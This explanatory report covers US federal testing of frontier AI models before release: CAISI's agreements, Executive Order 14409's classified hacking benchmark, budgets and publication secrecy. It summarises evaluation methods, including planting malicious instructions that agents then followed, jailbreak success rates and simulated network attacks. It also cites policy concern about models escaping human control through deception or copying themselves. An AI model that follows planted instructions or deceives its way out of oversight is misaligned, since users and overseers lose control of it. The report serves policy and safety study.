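# US federal testing of advanced AI models before release, and what the public is told about it

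## Who tests AI models for the US government, and under what kinds of rules

Since 2023, the US executive branch has set up several ways to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before their release. Some companies have signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. A presidential order of June 2026 added a classified test of models' hacking ability, and in September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a nonbinding safety accord. Congress has written none of this into law, and the arrangements rest on presidential instructions and the companies' consent. The White House finished one of the main documents, a framework, in August 2026 and has kept it from the public.

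### What a pre-deployment evaluation measures

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Testers measure ability by giving the model tasks that would matter if a hostile person had its help, such as finding a flaw in a widely used program and writing code to exploit it. They measure safeguards by trying to get past the training and filters that should make the model refuse. Much of this work is called red-teaming. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden's order on AI, defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer.

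A model's abilities and safeguards need separate tests because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Anyone who gets around the refusals, or steals a copy of the model and removes them, can then use that ability. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Biden's order likewise covered models with dangerous abilities even if the developer shipped them with protections. Testers also need results from the finished product, because testing only the stripped version doesn't show what an ordinary user could get out of the model.

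The clearest reason for a government to want access to AI models before release is hacking. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, but defenders have to write a fix and get it installed on every affected machine, so a few weeks' head start helps them a lot. Timing also matters because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its files, though it can shut off one that runs on its own servers.

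Early review also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research staff, says in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a review window may reveal models' weaknesses and ways to misuse them sooner. It also warns that the window may be too short to find the risks, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for hackers.

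### Statutes, orders, rules and agreements

The government can use four kinds of legal basis for testing, which differ in who creates them, whom they bind and how they end.

A statute is a law passed by Congress. It can bind companies, federal agencies and the president, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. The Constitution does not let a president repeal or amend a statute alone, according to the Congressional Research Service, as quoted in FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. Congress also controls federal spending, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models.

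An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A valid order has the force of law, but it mostly affects companies indirectly, through what the agencies then do. It cannot create new power over private firms, because that power has to come from the Constitution or an existing statute. Just Security, a legal analysis site, wrote that the administration therefore could not lawfully have used the June 2026 order to make AI developers obtain a license without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

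Orders are also easy to end. A later president can generally revoke or modify any of them, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. The Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. The public therefore cannot rely on an order's protections to last, and companies cannot rely on its limits on what the government may require of them. The June 2026 order says it creates no mandatory approval of new models, but the law firm Linklaters (2026) warned its clients that a president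 could revise or repeal that very easily and at any time.

An agency issues a rule, or regulation, using power that Congress has delegated to it. Rules have the force and effect of law and can bind companies directly. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the agency must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, whose default process is "notice and comment", in which the agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments before issuing the final version. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes these procedures as Congress's way of controlling the considerable power it has delegated. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) explains that repealing a rule generally takes the same process as making one. A new administration therefore needs months or years to repeal a rule it dislikes, but it could revoke an executive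 order within a day. None of the federal testing arrangements for frontier models is a rule.

A voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it, and only to its terms, which the parties can change without consulting anyone else. In May 2026, NIST announced that it had renegotiated CAISI's earlier agreements with companies to fit new directions from the commerce secretary. It held no public comment period first. Voluntary testing can start quickly, as soon as an agency and a willing company agree on terms. But the Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

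### The agencies and their roles

CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards and is not a regulator. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

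The Commerce Department also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on sensitive technology and can impose them without a company's consent. In June 2026, BIS directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI a model is therefore dealing with the same department that can restrict who uses it.

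The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and makes the codes that protect the government's secrets. It is part of the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. Under Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and can issue binding directives to those agencies. It also helps protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. According to the Brennan Center, by the time CISA took on the new work, the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since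 Trump took office.

The last two bodies are the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Treasury. ONCD is the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy among the agencies. The Treasury oversees the financial system, an obvious target for hackers, and Order 14409 put it in charge of forming a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate fixes for software flaws. The Brennan Center, a frequent critic of this administration, doubts that a department whose experience is in banking can lead a government-wide AI effort. That worry seems fair, although the order has the NSA and CISA work alongside the Treasury on testing.

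### From Order 14110 to Mythos

President Biden signed Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It told the commerce secretary to require reports, within 90 days, from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large, broadly trained model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order listed three examples:

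- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- escaping human control through deception

Until the secretary set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and how they were protected, and report the results of their red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on a few topics, including biological weapons, software exploits and whether a model could copy itself.

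The reporting provision required companies to report to the government, but they ran the tests themselves, and it did not require them to wait for government approval before a release. Because reporting was compulsory, the provision needed a basis in statute. Biden cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense.

The requirement lasted less than fifteen months. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110, one of 78 Biden-era actions listed in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The opening section of that order discusses diversity programs, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI. According to CIO Dive, Trump had considered the reporting requirement burdensome and bad for innovation. Three days later, another order directed agencies to remove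 barriers to American leadership in AI. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott, traces this policy shift through the rest of 2025, up to a December order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The voluntary part of Biden's policy outlasted the mandatory part, which ended in a day. His administration had created an AI Safety Institute within NIST, which reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under cover of national security. The center kept the job of testing American models. Lutnick also asked it to assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of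 American technology abroad. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI had continued under updated terms.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, brought testing back to the center of policy. It had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access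 into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all the flaws, and worked out many ways to exploit them, without human steering.

Anthropic itself decided against a general release and chose who would get the model early. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. The company had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

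The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026) reported that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. These accounts relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Within two months Trump, who had scrapped Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office, signed his own order on testing frontier models. According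 to the Congressional Research Service, Biden's order dealt with AI safety broadly, while Trump's focuses on security, especially against cyberattacks.

### Timeline

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Order 14110.
- 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Order 14110.
- June 3, 2025: the Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI.
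- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- May 5, 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Order 14409.
- June 12, 2026: the Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).
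- June 26, 2026: OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. News that the administration has cleared a broad launch follows on July 8.
- Early August 2026: the administration completes the voluntary framework that Order 14409 called for, according to an official in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).
- September 10, 2026: the framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
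- September 29, 2026: the White House presents its accord with six companies and a new executive order, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).
- October 4, 2026: the White House announces the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that oversees the accord.
- October 13, 2026: the public still cannot read the August framework, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).
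- Early December 2026: Congress has yet to enact a statute on federal pre-deployment testing.

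## How the Commerce Department's center tests models under agreements with companies

### What the agreements provide

CAISI's access to unreleased models dates from August 29, 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure models' abilities and risks and to reduce those risks. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies in collaboration with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

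*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company that launched a model without first showing it to the government would therefore have broken a promise, but it would not have acted illegally.

By May 2026 NIST had renegotiated both agreements, partly to reflect the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. NIST did not say which terms changed, but the stated purposes have shifted. In 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of advancing the science of AI safety. In 2026 NIST wrote of sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and helping the government understand AI abilities and international competition.

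The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced on May 5, 2026, let CAISI evaluate models before their public release, assess them again after deployment, and do related research. They also support testing in classified environments. NIST said the agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances.

NIST does not appear to have released the text of any of the five companies' agreements. Outsiders therefore can't see how long before a launch a company is supposed to hand over a model, whether it can refuse a particular test, or who decides whether the results become public. These terms matter because a company that provides a model two days before launch and one that provides it two months before could both truthfully say they take part in government testing.

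On May 11, 2026, in the testing program's first week, Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department's link to its announcement of the agreements led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website. The department gave no explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. A copy that NIST had emailed to subscribers remained online. Taking down a press release doesn't cancel an agreement.

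### How an evaluation works

There is no full public account of how CAISI now tests unreleased American models, but the main steps are fairly clear from NIST's announcements, what companies have written, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which describe its methods in detail.

An evaluation begins when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, which may be unfinished. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work that began with consultations and grew into a partnership in which both institutes could test the company's systems at various stages of development. Developers often also supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards. Early access gives the developer time to fix problems, but the model keeps changing during training, so early test results may not apply to the version that is released.

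CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Most of the Chinese models it has reported on are open-weight. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented cloud chips, using the settings the developer recommended.

The testers then choose what to measure, guided by CAISI's mandate to focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government who give feedback on evaluations. Evaluators from other agencies can take part directly, which makes sense because much of the relevant knowledge is outside CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has studied CAISI's budget, expects CAISI to develop its tests on weapons of mass destruction with partners such as the Energy Department.

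Many of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Other people can repeat tests that use public benchmarks, but a model may have seen the answers during training, so CAISI also builds private ones. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language.

For tasks that take many steps, the testers place the model inside a program that lets it issue commands, see the results and try again. In the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework. For hacking tasks and PortBench, it gave each model a budget of one million weighted tokens, a measure of how much text a model processes. A larger budget usually lets a model solve more tasks because it can keep trying. For hacking tests, the testers may also use a simulated company network, where the model can attack machines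 without harming anyone.

IFP points out that, besides running the benchmark, testers have to try different setups to find the one that brings out a model's full ability. They also have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it guessed an answer, or failed because the question was flawed. When testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to rule out a mistake in its setup.

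After testing a model, CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it. Anthropic said it used external testers' results in its overall risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. But according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release. NIST has not announced any rule on which officials receive the results or when the public does.

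### Forty evaluations on a small budget

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. NIST did not say how many took place before release or which companies' models they covered. The total is also hard to interpret because a brief check of one ability and a long study of several could each count as one evaluation.

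Given the center's budget, most of its tests were probably not very large. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years, for a total of about $15 million a year. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs around $350,000 in full, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

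The administration has requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, an 80% increase, so it evidently thinks current funding is too low. It prepared that figure before Mythos Preview came out. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, though this estimate may be high because IFP is arguing for a bigger budget.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, SC Media reported. In November the center still had no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the administration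 had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The staff seems to be better than all this would suggest. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

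### What CAISI has published

Early on, the institute reported on American models. In late 2024 it carried out the first joint US–UK evaluations, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The two governments published reports on both models.

The AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The first, released on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the performance gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

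The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as handling email, by planting malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

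The next report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, with 93.1% against 91.8%. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

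The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 1, 2026, shows best what an outsider can learn from a published evaluation. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its full set of nine benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick tests by their results, and found the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of the scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026):

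| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
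| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly keeps up on well-known public tests but falls far behind on the two non-public ones. It also does poorly on hacking, although CAISI estimated that score from only part of the tasks.

To combine the benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

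pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The testers estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. They then convert the abilities into points, with every 200 additional points roughly tripling the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

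CAISI gets its eight-month figure by placing these scores on a trend line of leading American models. The figure doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is close behind in mathematics and very far behind in hacking. But CAISI published the formula, the scores and the token budgets, so readers can see these differences. They can also compare its estimate with others, such as the three to six months that Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited in a letter to Secretary Lutnick.

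CAISI has also published unwelcome findings. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Seven months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its publication of the second finding is some evidence that its staff report what they measure.

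Later in 2026, NIST published a 21-page report on the abilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Then on July 23, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that covered only hacking. One test used 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far a model could get toward a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

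In the other test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the top American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems without human help once someone had given it a way in. They noted that a real target would be harder because their network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

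### What is missing about American models

Where scores are available, these reports on Chinese models also include American models, but only for comparison. The American models that CAISI names were already on the market. CAISI does not appear to have published a result on an unreleased American model since the two 2024 reports, though NIST has confirmed that CAISI tests such models.

The companies have mostly not filled this gap in their system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities, risks and testing. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for risks such as hacking, weapons and loss of control. The card's section on external testing does not name the organizations or give their results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the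 model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily people can monitor it.

Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. It took this as a sign that UK AISI is better at finding them, which is plausible given its larger staff. But CAISI may have found problems that neither it nor the companies disclosed. There is too little public information to tell which explanation is right.

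On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order (recounted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The Kimi K3 assessment came out six weeks later, so the pause either had an exception or did not cover Chinese models.

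Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained in August that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to publish "as appropriate" under the AI Action Plan. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report, released a month before the reported pause, already lacked such findings, so the executive order can't be the whole explanation for the missing results. Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports and the removal of the agreement details from the website.

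CAISI still publishes about methods. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks produced through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November the center asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The AP's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore a little too broad. But a document about how to test models does not show how a particular model performed.

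### Is the secrecy justified?

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential, most obviously to protect trade secrets. Competitors would gain a lot from knowing an unreleased model's abilities, its launch date, and how its developer trained it. Companies would be foolish to hand such models to an office that might reveal this information.

This argument is strong before a model's release but much weaker afterwards. Once a model is on sale, any customer can run a public benchmark on it, so the score can hardly be secret. CAISI itself published GPT-5.5's results on nine benchmarks. Some information, such as training methods and the inner workings of a company's filters, stays sensitive after launch, but a useful report could leave it out. New tools might also help. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data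 without exposing it.

Another reason is security, because a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would teach other people to do the same. Even Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican who asked the White House to let CAISI go on publishing, though only "to the extent possible", agreed that foreign theft and sabotage of AI systems are real risks. Some work, such as the NSA's classified hacking tests, will have to stay entirely secret. But summary scores carry far less risk than methods. The Kimi K3 assessment gave success rates for attacks on Chrome's code without explaining how to carry them out.

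The strongest argument against publishing test results is that companies take part voluntarily, and one that expects public embarrassment could stop. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in the program after the 2024 reports on their models. CAISI published its scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on May 1, 2026, and NIST announced agreements with three more companies four days later. OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the AP. UK AISI's findings appear in company documents, and for years it did not lose access as a result. However, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's testers before release.

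This evidence is limited. The recent scores for American models were flattering because they came from reports in which Chinese models did worse. Nobody knows how a company would react if CAISI announced, in the week the company launched a model, that the model had failed a safety test.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for everyone outside the arrangement. Other researchers can't check whether CAISI's tests were sound. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, CAISI warned that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' and gave the likely reasons, so readers can adjust for the difference. They can't do that for CAISI's evaluations of American models. Customers can't find out whether a developer fixed the problems that CAISI found. Some critics told the AP they fear that officials might soften findings to please companies, which outsiders would have no way to notice.

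The AP compared this with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests and share the data with the public. Carmakers also have trade secrets, but people can still look up a car's results. A similar approach for AI would keep results private until launch, then publish a summary of the tests, the model version, the scores and any fixes, leaving out whatever would help an attacker. Confidentiality before release seems well justified, but the case for saying nothing afterwards is much weaker, particularly when CAISI publishes the same kind of information about Chinese models.

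According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took it offline in June 2026, and its findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. Without a published evaluation, the public can't tell whether the test results supported the government's decision, contradicted it, or played no part in it.

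## How the June 2026 executive order sets up classified tests of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, brought the NSA into the testing of AI models. CAISI tests whatever it and a company agree on, whereas the order creates a category, the "covered frontier model", and gives the NSA's director the main say over which models belong in it. The order fills three pages in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3, which covers model testing, takes up less than one page.

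### Section 3, clause by clause

The opening of section 3 of the order puts three officials in charge: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director). They had 60 days, until August 1, to set up the testing system. They also had to consult the national cyber director (who heads ONCD), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the commerce secretary (acting through NIST's director).

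Section 3(a) requires officials to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Judging by CAISI's public work, officials could, for example, cover any model that completes CAISI's simulated attack on a company network in at least half of its attempts. The actual tasks and threshold are secret, but officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

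There are sensible reasons to keep the tasks secret. If they were public, developers could train a model on them, which would spoil the results, and foreign governments would learn which hacking skills worry the NSA most. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, has criticized the secrecy around the program but acknowledged that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*, Daily Signal).

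A secret threshold is harder for companies to plan around, though. Developers could work out before training whether a model would cross the computing threshold in Biden's order, but under Trump's, developers without access to the classified details can't be sure a model is covered until the government tells them. The newer approach has the advantage of measuring what a model can do, which computing power indicates only roughly.

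Section 3(a) then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but it isn't clear whether this means choosing the threshold, deciding that a particular model has crossed it, or both. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other officials from the Department of War. Commerce isn't on this second list, so the director can decide without consulting Commerce's CAISI, which had been testing frontier models for almost two years when Trump signed the order.

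Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers, that lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early

The framework for government access to a model must protect confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, include rules against misuse by insiders, and limit how the government uses the model and whom it tells about it. The order leaves the details of these protections to the framework.

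Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. A company can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and release its model whatever the government thinks of it. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House went further and denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, since that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". That is a strange description of an order that has the NSA test models, although the order gives nobody the power to stop a release.

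However, section 3(c) limits only section 3. Section 5(a) preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, warned that participation could become nearly mandatory because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Industry executives have also said that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety problems came up later (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal).

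### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government's access period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many news reports wrongly counted back from public release instead. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* described access 30 days before companies plan to release their models to the public, and CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment* made the same mistake. The Congressional Research Service and the Council on Foreign Relations both describe the timing correctly.

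The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. The government gets the model first, then the chosen companies, then the public. The order doesn't set a length for the middle stage. It also doesn't cover a developer that wants to go straight to a public launch, although the obvious solution would be to count back from the launch.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for only three days would still comply with the order, though perhaps not with the framework.

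### An imaginary model

Suppose a company called Northgate has almost finished a model called Heron. Its path through the process might look like this:

- **January 11, 2027:** Northgate asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model.
- **January 25:** The NSA's director consults the other officials and finds that Heron is above the threshold.
- **February 1:** Northgate gives the government access to Heron. Over the next month, federal testers study it while Northgate and officials choose the trusted partners.
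- **March 3:** The 30 days end. Northgate gives Heron to the partners, perhaps a bank, a power company and a maker of operating systems, which use it to look for flaws in their own software.
- **April 2:** Northgate releases Heron to the public.

The government gets Heron 60 days before the public does. If the 30 days ended at the public release, Northgate could wait until March 3, the same day the partners get Heron, to give it to the government.

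Some of these dates are guesses because the order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. It also doesn't specify how the NSA would reach its decision on January 25, a week before the 30-day access begins. Northgate would have to either let the testers use Heron earlier or run the benchmark itself, which would mean giving its staff access to classified material.

If the director had found Heron below the threshold, the process would have ended on January 25. Northgate could also have dropped out at any other point, or never asked.

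### Where the order is silent

The NSA covers a model because it is good at hacking, so every covered model is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the order sets no further standard that a covered model must meet before release, so being covered doesn't mean failing a test. Suppose that in mid-February the testers find Heron can break into a utility's network without human help, and its safeguards do nothing to prevent this. The order doesn't require Northgate to fix the safeguards or delay the launch, and it gives the government no right to more time. Officials could try to persuade Northgate to wait or turn to another law, but a company can't tell from the order which to expect.

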